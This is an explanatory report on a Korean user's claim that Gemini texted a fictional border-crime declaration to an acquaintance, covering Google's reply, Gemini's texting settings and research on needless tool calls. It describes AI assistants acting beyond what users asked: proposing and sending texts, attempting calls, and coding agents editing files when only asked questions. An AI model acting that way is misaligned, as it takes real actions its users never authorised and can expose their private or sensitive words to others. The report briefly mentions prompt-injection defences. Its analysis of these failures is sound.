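# Gemini's Unwanted Text Messages to Users' Contacts in Korea, January 2026

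## What Korean users reported in January 2026, and what Google said

In January 2026, a smartphone user in South Korea wrote on social media that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, had texted an acquaintance a "declaration of illegal entry" into China. Gemini had written the declaration during a conversation about an invented scenario, and the user said Gemini first suggested sending it to someone. Other Android users then described similar behaviour, with Gemini attempting a phone call in one case and a text in another. Google responded that the user may have confirmed the text before Gemini sent it.

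The central claim concerns one message to one person, and there is little public record of it. It still caused a stir in Korea. Assistants like Gemini had gone from answering questions to doing things on people's phones, and outsiders could not tell whether the software was at fault or the user had pressed the wrong button.

### An assistant that can send texts

"Gemini" is the name of both a Google AI model and the assistant app that Google built on it. In a conversation, the model produces text that only the person looking at the screen sees. To do anything beyond that, it has to issue a tool call, a structured command for other software to carry out, such as "send this text to this contact". People in the field call an AI system that carries out actions this way an agent.

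Gemini can operate only its connected apps, such as Messages or Phone. Android also has app permissions, which let an app use functions like SMS or the contact list. The Korean dispute is mostly about a third control, the confirmation prompt, which is the question or button the assistant uses to ask whether to go ahead with a particular action.

According to Google's help page *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, users can ask Gemini to send texts through the phone's default messaging app and to help write and edit them. The connection to Messages works automatically, subject to the phone's app permissions and other settings, so users may well have an assistant that can text their contacts without having sought one out. Gemini can also place phone calls on Android, which is relevant to one of the other Korean claims.

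Many Koreans had the Gemini app by then, but far fewer relied on it than on OpenAI's ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's iron grip in Korea loosens as Gemini quickly gains ground*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article from around the end of February 2026, cites a survey of 1,600 adults by the research firm Consumer Insights, in which 60 percent mainly used ChatGPT and 25 percent mainly used Gemini. In the month before the article, 458,901 accounts downloaded the Gemini app, about 77,000 more than a month earlier. The article also cites the data firm IGAWorks, which counted 123,647 monthly Gemini users. That count is hard to reconcile with nearly four times as many downloads in the same month, and the survey is probably the better guide.

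An office worker surnamed Ma told Korea JoongAng Daily that she used Gemini for serious work because Google's various AI services "are interconnected". Google was adding more connections when the complaints appeared. Asia Business Daily's *Gemini Becomes a Personal Assistant* reported that on January 14 Google announced Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini look for answers in a user's own Gmail and Google Photos. There is no sign that this feature played any part in the texts, and searching a user's mailbox is different from texting their contacts.

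### The declaration of illegal entry

The main source for the case is *I Never Sent That*, an English-language article in the Korean business newspaper Asia Business Daily. The article dates its information to January 29. It calls the user only "A", as is usual in Korea for keeping a person anonymous. It says A's social media post was made "recently", so the post probably dates from January. It gives no date for the text message but says it was sent in the early morning.

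A was talking with Gemini about a hypothetical scenario in which someone enters China illegally, and Gemini wrote a declaration of illegal entry for the scenario. According to A, "Gemini suddenly said it would send the declaration and asked for confirmation." Taken aback, A replied, "Why would you send that?" Gemini immediately sent the message to an acquaintance A was not particularly close to.

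A longer version appears in AI Scroll's *Gemini Reliability Crisis*, a roundup of complaints about Gemini by a writer who signs as "Editor J". It covers events of early March 2026, so it came out at least a month after the newspaper's report. In this version, Gemini turned the conversation into a declaration to Xi Jinping, China's president. The text described A as "arriving in a small boat" and carried A's signature. It went to a work colleague at 5 a.m.

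None of that contradicts Asia Business Daily, since five o'clock is early morning and a colleague can easily be an acquaintance one isn't close to. But AI Scroll credits the story only to "reports in Korea" without naming any, so it is unclear whether the extra details come from A's post, another newspaper, or somebody's retelling. It also gives the document a slightly different name, "declaration of illegal immigration", presumably because of translation. The boat and the president make the story funnier and easier to remember, but they are also the kind of detail people add when retelling a story, so it seems wise to treat them with caution.

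A more serious difference is that AI Scroll's roundup omits A's statement that Gemini asked first, along with A's reply, "Why would you send that?" It mentions a request for confirmation only when describing Google's defence. Anyone who read only this version would think that the user accused Gemini of sending a text without asking, and that Google denied it. Asia Business Daily reported a stranger complaint, in which A said that Gemini asked, received that startled question in reply, and sent the text anyway.

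Neither article explains how this acquaintance became the recipient. Perhaps A had mentioned the person earlier, or had given a character in the story a name that matched an entry in the contact list. Perhaps Gemini picked the contact with no prompting, which would be much more alarming. It would also help to know whether the prompt showed the recipient's name, and whether A was typing or speaking. A user who sees "Send to" followed by a real colleague's name is much better warned than one who sees only an offer to "send the declaration", which might sound like part of the story.

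### What other users described

After A's story came out, other Android users shared their own. Asia Business Daily relays two of these accounts, both anonymous and one sentence long. One user said Gemini went out of control during a conversation and "tried to call the National Human Rights Commission", the Korean state body that handles complaints about rights violations. Another had asked Gemini for advice about a crush, and "it tried to send a message directly to that person."

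Both accounts use the word "tried", and neither user claims that a call connected or a message arrived. AI Scroll repeats the story about the crush, also as an attempt, and leaves out the one about the commission. Its headline and opening refer in the plural to "Unauthorized Texts" that Gemini sent to "users' real contacts", but the body of the article describes only one completed text.

Each of these two accounts is only one sentence long, which is too little to establish what the users meant by "tried." Most likely, Gemini showed a prompt offering to call or text, and the user refused or closed it. If so, the accounts make the first half of A's story easier to believe, because two more people say that Gemini moved from conversation to action without being asked. They also fit Google's position quite well, because a confirmation prompt is meant to let users stop such actions. Something else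 may have stopped the call and the text, such as a missing permission or the user quickly ending the call.

A second case of Gemini actually sending a message appears outside the Korean reports. *Critical Gemini AI Error*, a blog post by Workalizer, a company that sells monitoring tools for Google's office software, summarises a thread in Google's support forums. According to the summary, a user was drafting a sensitive message about a medical situation when Gemini skipped the confirmation prompt and texted an informal draft to the user's manager. The user had stored an instruction in Gemini's "Saved Info" settings telling it not to send messages.

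If the summary is accurate, this is a worse failure than the one in Korea, because the user got no prompt and had forbidden the action beforehand. But the evidence for it is weaker. Workalizer gives no date or country and does not quote the user, and it has an obvious interest in alarming stories about Gemini because it sells oversight of Gemini. A volunteer in the forum explained how to revoke the app's access to SMS and contacts, which was sensible advice whether or not the volunteer believed every detail. The thread is some evidence that A may not be alone, but it can't confirm what happened on A's phone, particularly since the two users' accounts differ on the central fact of whether a prompt appeared.

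### Google's reply

Asia Business Daily paraphrased Google as saying that the user may have selected "Yes" on the confirmation screen that asks whether to send the message. According to AI Scroll, Google Korea said that the user may have answered "yes" when Gemini asked for confirmation, or may have tapped the "send" button, and that Gemini does not send messages without the user's prior consent. Neither article quotes the statement word for word, names a spokesperson or gives the statement's date.

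The two paraphrases describe different ways of answering. Selecting "Yes" on a screen takes a tap, which leaves little to interpret. Answering "yes" in the conversation means that the user typed or said something, and some part of the system then had to interpret it. A describes an answer in words. If the newspaper's paraphrase is exact, Google was talking about a tap, which A never mentioned. If the longer version is closer to what Google said, the company had allowed for an answer in words, though it had a plain "yes" in mind.

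Google's "may have" offered only a possibility. In neither version of its reply did the company claim to have checked A's conversation and found a yes. That could be because it did not know which account was A's, or because it has good reason not to discuss a user's private chats with reporters. Still, the reply only describes how Gemini normally behaves. The assurance that Gemini never sends without prior consent also describes the design, and A's complaint was that the phone did not follow the design one morning. "Consent" can mean that a person understood and agreed to a particular message going to a particular contact, or merely that the software registered an agreement, which can happen without the person's understanding or agreement.

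Both versions of Google's reply address only the last step, the confirmation prompt. They don't explain why Gemini would propose texting a fictional confession to a real person or where it got the recipient, and they don't mention the two attempts that other users described. These questions seem more interesting, and they would remain even if the user did tap "Yes" by mistake. Both articles point out that if people can approve a message without realising it during a conversation, sensitive material can reach the wrong person even when the prompt works as Google describes. Asia Business Daily adds that people in the industry expect more unintended actions as agents spread, and that calls for technical and institutional safeguards are growing, though it names nobody who has made such calls.

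Google and A agree that Gemini asked whether to send the message. As far as the two articles show, Google did not dispute that Gemini wrote the declaration or that the text went out. It remains unclear what happened after Gemini asked. A may have tapped or said something that A has forgotten or left out, the software may have taken "Why would you send that?" for a yes, or the message may have gone out regardless of A's answer. Each would be a different kind of fault, and only the first fits Google's explanation well.

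### How good the evidence is

Everything known about the declaration comes from one anonymous person's social media post. Asia Business Daily doesn't link to the post or name the platform, and it doesn't indicate that a reporter spoke to A, saw the phone or contacted the acquaintance. Neither Asia Business Daily nor AI Scroll shows a screenshot of the conversation, the prompt or the text as it arrived, and neither refers to any log from the phone or from Google. The Korean-language reports that AI Scroll alludes to may contain better evidence, so the lack of screenshots in these two articles shouldn't count heavily against A. Still, readers of the two articles are relying on A's memory of a confusing moment in the early morning.

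The body of the newspaper article is a better guide than its headline, "The Culprit Was AI", which goes well beyond the text. The body attributes every step to A, who "claimed" or "explained" it, and includes Google's alternative explanation.

The evidence that a Korean user made this complaint is about as strong as a newspaper report and a company's response can provide. It seems likely that a text really went out after a prompt from Gemini, because Google advertises that Gemini can send texts, and the company explained the sending when it could have questioned whether it happened. A's story also includes a confirmation prompt, which is Google's best defense. Someone inventing a story about a rogue assistant would have no reason to include that detail.

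The claim that A never approved the message is much less certain. The only evidence for it is A's word, and A had a motive to remember it that way because the message had just confessed a border crime to a near-stranger. People also often tap things by accident and then sincerely deny it. The details about the hour, the colleague, the boat and Xi Jinping are even less certain, because they come from a single secondary page that names no source.

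Asia Business Daily has two identically worded copies of the article online, and neither includes a correction or a follow-up from A or Google. AI Scroll covers several Gemini faults and reports that Google staff admitted a problem in three cases other than the texts. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, called one "an annoying infinite looping bug" and acknowledged "stability issues" in the service through which outside developers use Gemini. Engineers traced lost chat histories to a background process and blocked it. On the texts, AI Scroll reports only the suggestion that the user said yes. Neither article mentions an investigation into A's case or a fix, though Google may have done either without announcing it.

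The missing logs matter because, without a record of what the software did, an honest report of a malfunction can sound exactly like a false excuse. In 2023 a Korean man sent a victim 103 emails, some with screenshots of sexual videos. At his trial, his lawyer blamed a malfunctioning AI program on the man's mobile device. *"AI Did It"... But It Was a Lie After All*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that neither the man nor his lawyer could show what the AI had supposedly done, or how. In February 2025 a judge at the Busan District Court's Dongbu branch fined him 5 million won, roughly 3,500 US dollars. The comparison is unfair to A in most respects, because A faced no charge, volunteered the story, and was describing one text from an app that does send texts.

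A simple record of this kind would be enough for A's text. A screenshot of the conversation would show how Gemini worded the prompt, whether it named the acquaintance, and what A wrote back. A timestamped log of the tool call could show whether a button tap came before it. Workalizer advises anyone with a similar complaint to send it to Google through the app's feedback form and tick the box that attaches system logs. Neither Asia Business Daily nor AI Scroll reports that A did so.

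## How Gemini sends a text message from an Android phone

Google's help pages explain how to text someone with Gemini, but they don't describe in technical detail what happens between the request and the delivery. Together with Google's privacy notice, they cover much of the sequence. The rest, including the part about the confirmation prompt, is inference.

### From a draft to a sent message

The main example on Google's messaging help page begins as a writing task. The user asks for help with a message congratulating a contact on "their 25th anniversary". Gemini writes one, the user answers, "Actually, make it a haiku," and Gemini rewrites it. Then the user types "Send it to" and the contact's name.

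The first two requests only change the text on the screen, while the last one sends a poem to somebody's phone. Each time, the user writes a short remark in the same chat. The user doesn't copy the poem, open another app or look up a number. The conversation already contains the poem and the recipient's name by the last request, which only adds the instruction to send it.

Gemini has more to do when, for example, a user asks for a colouring-book image of a knight fighting a giant cat and then says, "Send it to my wife and ask her to print it." Gemini has to work out who the wife is and write the message asking her to print the picture. Unless the phone shows a preview, the wife reads that message before the user does.

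In both examples, the user says "send". The Korean user known as A said Gemini itself brought up sending the declaration of illegal entry, and none of Google's examples on the page show Gemini doing this.

### What happens after "send it"

Google tells users to ask Gemini to send a text in any way that "feels natural and conversational" rather than with a fixed command, so the model has to determine whether a remark is a request to send a message. Users can type "@Messages" to specify the app, but don't have to.

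Google described the next step most fully on the January 2025 version of the page, when it still called connected apps "extensions". Gemini looked for an extension that could help it give "a more helpful response", and if it found one, it automatically passed on information from the conversation. On a newer page about connected apps, Google writes that "if an app is available, Gemini automatically uses it." These descriptions are the closest Google comes to documenting the tool call, and neither includes the command's format. The command presumably contains a recipient, the text and perhaps a choice of app, since the phone would need those to send a message.

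Google's example in January 2025 was a search for nearby coffee shops, for which Gemini sends the user's location to Google Maps. Few people would mind if Gemini opened a map unprompted, but the same description also covers an app that can text the user's boss. It says Gemini uses an app when the app would help. This loose help-page wording doesn't show that Gemini texts people whenever a text seems useful, but it doesn't rule out Gemini proposing one.

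The choice of recipient is better documented, though not fully. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its attached questions and answers, Gemini uses several kinds of data to make calls and send messages, including contact information, the phone's calling and messaging logs, and the user's saved Gemini activity. It uses this data to pick an app and to "help you connect with the right person". If the user previously had Google Assistant, the older voice assistant that Gemini is replacing, Google may also import up to 90 days of requests such as "Send a message to Sasha".

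Gemini can draw on a user's past calls and messages as well as the name in the request. Google doesn't explain how Gemini chooses between two contacts with the same name, or what it does when the user names nobody. Gemini can also use Google Maps to text a recipient who isn't a contact, such as "the nearest pizza place." It can't message group chats, which limits a mistaken text to one recipient.

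By default, Gemini messages a contact through the app it last used to message them. Gemini could therefore respond to the same request by sending an SMS to one friend and a WhatsApp message to another, without the user naming either app.

The least documented part is what the user sees next. The January 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 versions of Google's English help page describe no preview, "Send" button or confirmation question. The March version, the closest in date to the Korean complaints, has the same haiku example and the same general advice to "Follow the on-screen instructions". Google's WhatsApp page from November 2026 describes no confirmation step either.

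Gemini very probably shows a confirmation prompt at least some of the time, even though the help page doesn't mention one. Google referred to a prompt when it answered the Korean complaint, and A described one too. Help pages often leave out screens that users will find self-explanatory. The omission matters mainly because users can't learn from the page whether to expect a prompt before every text, whether it will show the full message and the recipient's name, or whether they can answer it by voice.

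Asia Business Daily mentions another step: before sending a text, the system "checks whether it is linked with Google Assistant." This may reflect an older arrangement. In January 2025, the Messages extension supported only English, and Google told users that Gemini could send messages in other languages with help from Google Assistant. The English-only restriction no longer appears in the March 2026 version. If A's phone still used Assistant for Korean requests, the prompt A saw may have come from Assistant's software, which has its own prompts. Neither the newspaper nor Google has said which software handled A's text.

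Gemini needs SMS permission and uses the phone's default messaging app, so it presumably passes the finished text and a number to the phone's messaging software, and the recipient sees a text from the user's own number. Google warns that messages created with Gemini are not end-to-end encrypted, so people other than the sender and recipient may be able to read them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, says that when someone writes a message with a tool like this, the company behind it usually receives at least a temporary copy.

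That is bad for privacy but could help settle a dispute like A's. The data Google collects includes interaction logs and information about the steps its technologies take to carry out a task. If activity saving is on, Google keeps a user's Gemini activity for 18 months unless the user changes the period or deletes the activity. These details come from the notice as of October 2026, and Google may have collected less in January. Still, a record of A's conversation probably existed somewhere, and A could probably have looked up at least part of it.

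### The settings, and what turning them off does

A user who wants to keep Gemini from texting has several settings to find, and they are in different places.

| Setting | Default | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Messages connection in Gemini | On for most users | Gemini can't text through Messages, and offers to reconnect it if the user asks for a text |
| SMS permission for the Google app | Google's help page gives none | The Messages connection stops working |
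| Contacts permission for the Google app | Google's help page gives none | Gemini can still text contacts saved to the user's Google Account |
| Keep Activity | On for adults | Texting still works on the phone, but not from a smartwatch, and requests that need Google Maps may fail |
| Calls and messages without unlocking | Google's help page gives none | The user has to unlock the phone first |

The exception to the first default is that people who upgraded from Google Assistant with the Personal Results setting turned off may have to connect Messages themselves. For everyone else, the connection is ready as soon as the permissions are granted.

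Gemini's permissions are easy to miss because they belong to the Google app. Android Authority explains that the Gemini app on Android is a shortcut to functions in the Google app. Someone who looks up Gemini in Android's settings therefore finds no permissions to remove. Revoking the Google app's SMS access also removes Gemini's. This is probably a more reliable way to block texts than disconnecting Messages inside Gemini, because Android enforces the permission, while disconnecting Messages depends on Gemini following its own setting.

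Neither step stops every kind of message. WhatsApp has its own connection, which also works automatically, and Google doesn't list SMS permission among its requirements. Gemini can also reply to messages from notifications. In Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, a user asks Gemini to read messages from "my mom" and then says, "Reply saying sounds good." Another example, "Reply saying no, but in a nice way", leaves the wording to Gemini. This function is part of the Utilities app, now called Device assistance on Google's WhatsApp page, and needs access to notifications. A user who wanted to prevent these replies would have to disconnect that app separately.

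The Keep Activity setting mainly controls whether Google saves the user's chats and uses them to improve its products, with some help from human reviewers. It is the most misleading setting because its name sounds as if it limits what Gemini does. Notebookcheck's *Google Gemini keeps reviewed chats for three years* quotes Google's statement that the setting is on by default for people aged 18 or over. Turning it off shortens the normal storage of future chats to 72 hours, but Gemini can still send texts. By November 2026, Google's WhatsApp page called the setting "History", which describes it better.

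Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* explains how to let Gemini place calls and send texts while the phone is locked. There is no particular reason to think that A's phone was locked when the text went out in the early morning, because A was in the middle of a conversation with Gemini.

EFF argues that phone makers should add a single permission that lets users block the phone's AI from a given app, just as they already control access to location. This would be an improvement, because users currently have to know about Gemini's app list, the Google app's permissions and Android's notification access to get the same result.

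### How texting became easier between 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Google was still releasing the Messages extension gradually. Users had to have Gemini Apps Activity (later renamed Keep Activity) on, and the Google app needed permission to access SMS and contacts. The extension took requests only in English and didn't work on the lock screen. Google wrote that the extension "might be on by default", depending on the user's settings.

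By March 2026 Google had dropped most of those conditions. It no longer required activity saving on the phone, and it only suggested granting contacts permission "for a better experience". It said Messages "will work automatically" if the phone's settings allowed it. Gemini could also send pictures, but it still couldn't read or summarise messages directly from the messaging app.

The June 2026 version adds that texting "isn't available in Live chats", which are spoken conversations with Gemini. The March version doesn't include this restriction, but that doesn't prove texting worked in Live chats then. Google gives no reason for the restriction. A stray remark could most easily be mistaken for an answer in a spoken conversation, but the restriction may have nothing to do with accidental texts.

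Most of these changes make sense for someone who wants to text while cooking or driving. But each requirement Google dropped had also stopped some people from texting through Gemini, including people who didn't intend to.

### The change of July 7, 2025

Until July 2025, turning off Gemini Apps Activity also disabled the Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities extensions. In late June, Google told users by email that from July 7 Gemini would be able to help with all four "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". The change caused a public argument six months before the Korean complaints.

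Many readers took this to mean that Google was overriding an opt-out. Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) complained that the email didn't make clear what "help you use" meant or explain how to turn the features off. Gizmodo's *Google to Gemini Users* went further, with a headline claiming that Google would read people's texts even if they objected. The security company Malwarebytes saw a contradiction between the automatic rollout and Google's promise that features already turned off would stay off, and its *No thanks* (2025) told Google, "Don't turn on settings that we've never asked for."

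In a statement that all three outlets printed, Google replied that the update was "good for users". It said they could now send messages, start calls and set timers without letting Google review their chats or use them to improve its AI models, and could still disconnect the apps at any time. Android Authority, which had asked for the clarification, updated its article less than a day after publishing it and concluded that there was "no major reason to worry". 9to5Google's *No, Gemini is not making a ‘concerning’ privacy change* argued that several publications had "greatly misconstrued" the email. On this reading, the change improved privacy because people who didn't want Google to log their chats no longer had to give up basic functions. heise online's *Less data for training* took a similar view.

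The defenders were mostly right about privacy. Saving a user's chats and connecting an app are separate settings. This resolves the contradiction that Malwarebytes saw, because the Messages extension stayed off if the user had turned it off directly. Gizmodo's headline was wrong about Messages, which didn't let Gemini read texts before or after the change. Utilities could read messages in notifications but, according to EFF, only if the user had given Gemini access to notifications.

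The critics had a better point about defaults. If a user had turned off activity saving to stop Google from keeping their chats, Gemini also couldn't text anyone through the Messages extension. After July 7 it could, if the permissions were in place, unless the user noticed the email and found the right page. Google's assurances about review and training don't address that change. Android Authority came close to this concern when it asked whether Gemini would be able to "read or send messages" by default, but most of the argument was about reading.

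The July update probably made no difference to A. It affected texting only for users who had turned off activity saving, which is on by default for adults, and nothing in the Korean reports suggests that A had done so.

### What Google has published about asking first

Most of Google's statements about confirmation concern features other than ordinary texting. Its security team published the earliest, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, in June 2025. It describes several defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI in an email, document or web page. One defence is a "user confirmation framework" that lets Gemini require a user's approval for "certain actions". In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all events on a Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events it has found and asks the user to confirm.

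That would be a good model for a text, because the user sees exactly what is about to happen. But Google didn't say in the post that sending a text was one of the "certain actions", and wrote only that risky operations "may trigger" a request for confirmation.

In November 2025, two months before the Korean complaints, Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* introduced Gemini Agent, an experimental feature for tasks with several steps, such as organising an inbox or booking a car. Google wrote that it had designed Gemini to ask the user before "critical actions" such as buying something or sending a message. This statement was about using Gemini Agent, not about all texts from Gemini.

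A almost certainly wasn't using Gemini Agent, which requires a Google AI Ultra subscription, works only in English and is only for people in the United States, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Users review each proposed task and tap "Decline" or "Confirm", or tap "Confirm all" to approve the whole list. Google says its safeguards don't guarantee protection against every risk.

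Another feature, screen automation, lets Gemini operate certain Android apps through their screens, and Google does offer it in Korea. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says that Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends communications such as a message to the user's driver. But screen automation doesn't work on apps that are available as connected apps, so this statement doesn't cover an ordinary text sent through Messages either. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* has nearly the same wording.

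There may be a technical reason for the weak phrase "aims to ask". Developers can write ordinary program code that holds every outgoing message until the user taps a button, regardless of the model's output. Or they can have the model determine which actions are serious enough to need confirmation, which it will sometimes get wrong. 9to5Google's coverage of Chrome's AI agent quotes Google as using both "deterministic and model-based checks". The software checks a fixed list before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, while the agent "will try to pause" before it sends messages.

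Google hasn't said on its help pages whether program code enforces the confirmation prompt for Messages or the model asks in the chat and interprets the answer. If code enforces it, a startled question in the chat shouldn't be enough to send a text. A's account is easier to explain if the model interprets the answer.

Google's wording about user confirmation is firmer for phone calls than for texts. On some Pixel phones, Gemini can call a business and speak for the user, for instance to book a table. It first shows what information it plans to share, and Google tells users, "You must review this info and agree before Gemini will initiate the call," without the qualifier "aims to." A similar statement about texts, if accurate, would resolve much of the uncertainty about how Gemini is supposed to behave.

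By October 2026, Google also offered users four choices for how often Gemini asks permission before it takes actions: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Google doesn't specify in its description of these choices whether they apply to texts. If they do, a user who picks "Always allow" might get no prompt before later messages.

Google also writes in *Android's Agentic Future* that Gemini begins to automate a task "only when you tell it to". This statement is about automating apps, but if it also covered texting, it would be the published statement that A's story contradicts most directly. In its privacy notice, however, Google warns users to take care because Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly".

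## Telling an instruction from a story or a draft

According to A, Gemini offered to send the declaration of illegal entry without being asked. If so, the problem began before the confirmation prompt appeared, when Gemini went from writing a document for a story to proposing to text it to a real person.

Users give an instruction to act when they speak for themselves and tell the assistant to do something that has an effect outside the chat. A line in a story isn't such an instruction, because the user is narrating or speaking as a character. A request for a draft or advice isn't one either, because the user has asked only for text on the screen and is free to do nothing with it.

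### Four remarks in a chat

Four invented remarks show how the definition works. The only part of A's conversation that Asia Business Daily quotes is the startled question about sending.

"Write the declaration" is an instruction to write text, but not to send it. The user may want to read the result, laugh at it and forget it. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* treats similar wording as a request for a draft. It lists "Create a thank you note to a colleague" as a way to get one, even though the request mentions who the note is for.

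"Now I hand it to the official" is part of the story. The official is fictional, and a good reply would be the next scene, in which the official reads the document and perhaps calls a guard. Even taken literally, the sentence contains no request, because the user is the one handing over the document.

Korean can blur this difference. Speakers often leave out the subject, and in the informal style the same verb form can be a statement or a command, so "bonae" can mean "I send it" or "send it". The two articles don't say how A phrased the story, but someone writing fiction in casual Korean could easily type a line that could be read either way.

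A user who asks "What should I say to her?" probably has a real woman and a real message in mind, which makes the question riskier than the line about the official. But the user is asking for suggestions, and may decide to say something else or nothing. The Korean user who asked about a crush seems to have made this kind of request before Gemini tried to message the crush.

If a user means "Send it to her" as an instruction, Gemini has to identify which text to send and to whom. But in a story, the same words could be one character's order to another, so Gemini can't rely on words such as "send" to recognize an instruction. It has to track whether the story is still going on.

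Users do step out of stories, sometimes without warning, so Gemini can't ignore every request made during one either. When a remark could be either part of the story or a real request, it makes sense for Gemini to stay in the story. If that is a mistake, the user has to repeat the request, but if Gemini mistakes a line of the story for a request, it texts fiction to someone else.

Researchers have begun to write tests for this distinction. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes an item that begins "Hypothetically, if someone said" and then quotes an order to output the word BLUE. The model must classify the order as a direct instruction or quoted content, without carrying it out. A similar test with a texting tool would be closer to A's situation, because a mistake could send someone a text instead of only displaying a wrong word.

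### Why Gemini might offer to send a declaration

Three hypotheses about why Gemini made the offer seem worth considering, and they don't exclude one another.

One possible explanation is that people write declarations in order to submit them. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and submission is a more likely next step after a completed declaration than after a poem or a diary entry.

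An experiment on tool calls gives this idea some support. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests that supplied the inputs for a tool that couldn't fulfil them. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool looks up Nintendo Switch games, and it needs a title and a region, both of which the request supplies. In all 5,050 test cases, the right response was to call no tool.

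The five small models, which anyone can download, called the useless tool in 11 to 42 percent of cases. The rate never exceeded 0.16 percent when the researchers paired requests and tools at random, but it rose as high as 90 percent when the tool had more blanks and the request filled them all. When the researchers replaced one of the tool's blanks with something the request didn't mention, wrong calls fell by 58 percent for one model and 83 percent for another. So many of the errors happened because the request's details fit the tool's blanks, even though the tool did the wrong job.

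A texting tool presumably has fields for a recipient and a message. A declaration supplies the message and usually an addressee. But the users in the experiment at least wanted to look something up, while A reported not wanting to contact anyone. The tested models are also much smaller than the ones Google uses in its app. The experiment makes the hypothesis more believable but doesn't show that Gemini has the same weakness.

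The model may also have sent the text because a delivery was the likely next event in the story. A character who has written a declaration will probably give it to someone, and a model continuing the story would normally narrate that with a sentence like "The official takes the paper." A model with a texting tool can produce a tool call instead.

*Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this could happen. Human readers treat quotation marks or the words "once upon a time" as changing the status of everything that follows. For a model, the paper argues, these markers are just more text and carry no more weight than the words they mark. The paper does not measure this effect, and its argument can't be the full explanation, since chatbots write a great deal of fiction without acting it out. But it does suggest that saying "this is only hypothetical" at the start of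 a long chat may be weak protection by the end.

The remaining hypothesis is that Gemini made the offer partly because it had a texting tool, which was presumably available throughout A's chat. Researchers have studied this possibility much more than the other two.

### Models that call tools they don't need

The usual starting point is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), a benchmark for function calling, which is another term for making tool calls. In its irrelevance tests, a model gets a request and one or more tools that don't help with it, and it passes if it calls none of them. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 240 of these tests in the original set and 884 in a later "live" set.

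Unneeded tool calls are often easy to understand. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a model that called a tool for searching lawsuits when given the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas". That model made an unneeded call in 17 of the 240 original tests, and two comparison models did so in 11 and 6. These rates are fairly low, but many of the tests are easy because the tool has almost nothing to do with the request.

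*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) made the choice harder. All but 258 of its 3,652 test questions come with tools from the same subject area. The model has to choose whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that it can't help. On the 258 questions without any tool, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call 67 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 26 percent of the time, on a much smaller sample.

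Ross and colleagues blame the training data. Public datasets mostly show a model with tools calling one of them, and seldom show it answering without them. Training on better examples brought the rate for one of their small models down from 16 to 1.9 percent, but some of their attempts made models too reluctant to call tools that users needed. Google would face the same trade-off with texting, because an assistant that keeps asking for confirmation after a clear request would annoy people.

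Those models are now old, but later work finds the same problem. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemini models, among others, on 500 questions that models can answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got each question without any tool, and then with a related tool that was no use for it, such as a lookup service for astronomical data. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the useless tool in 7.8 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three, in 26 percent.

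Having a tool available also changed the models' answers when they didn't call it. Flash-Lite answered 99.4 percent of the questions correctly without a tool and 23.4 percent with one available. With a weather tool, it no longer named the instrument that measures wind speed and instead replied that it could only provide weather information. Apparently, a tool's presence can change which questions a model treats as part of its task. Adding one sentence of instructions about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4 percent, so app makers have some influence over this effect.

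These figures are the most relevant to the Korean case because they concern Gemini, but they don't measure how often Gemini offers unwanted texts. A needless lookup is harmless, and Google may have trained its models to be more careful with messages. Google had also brought Gemini 3 to the app by November 2025, so A was probably using a newer model.

Some newer models still have this problem. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 makes some useless tool calls and misses some useful ones. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small Tamil-language model, during development, called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none. One of those calls was a Wikipedia search for "hi".

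The Agaram researchers also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, but the model still made needless calls. When they subtracted this pattern while the model was running, needless calls fell from 176 to 126. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. By analogy, Gemini could have had ample signs that A was writing fiction and still produced the offer. If so, a clearer label on the story might not have helped A much.

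Of the three hypotheses, only the availability of the texting tool could explain everything the Korean users described. The nature of the document explains the declaration well but not the attempted call to the National Human Rights Commission, and the story hypothesis doesn't fit the user with a crush, who wasn't telling one. But tool availability alone isn't enough, because most people with the same tool never report such an offer. The best guess is that the declaration, the story or both prompted Gemini to use the texting tool it had available.

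### When a question leads to an action

Most of the tests above use a single request, but A's offer came during a conversation. In longer exchanges, models can also make the mistake of treating a question as an instruction.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested this with coding agents, which edit software for their users. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another AI model continue each one in the user's role. In one version of the test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, still edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

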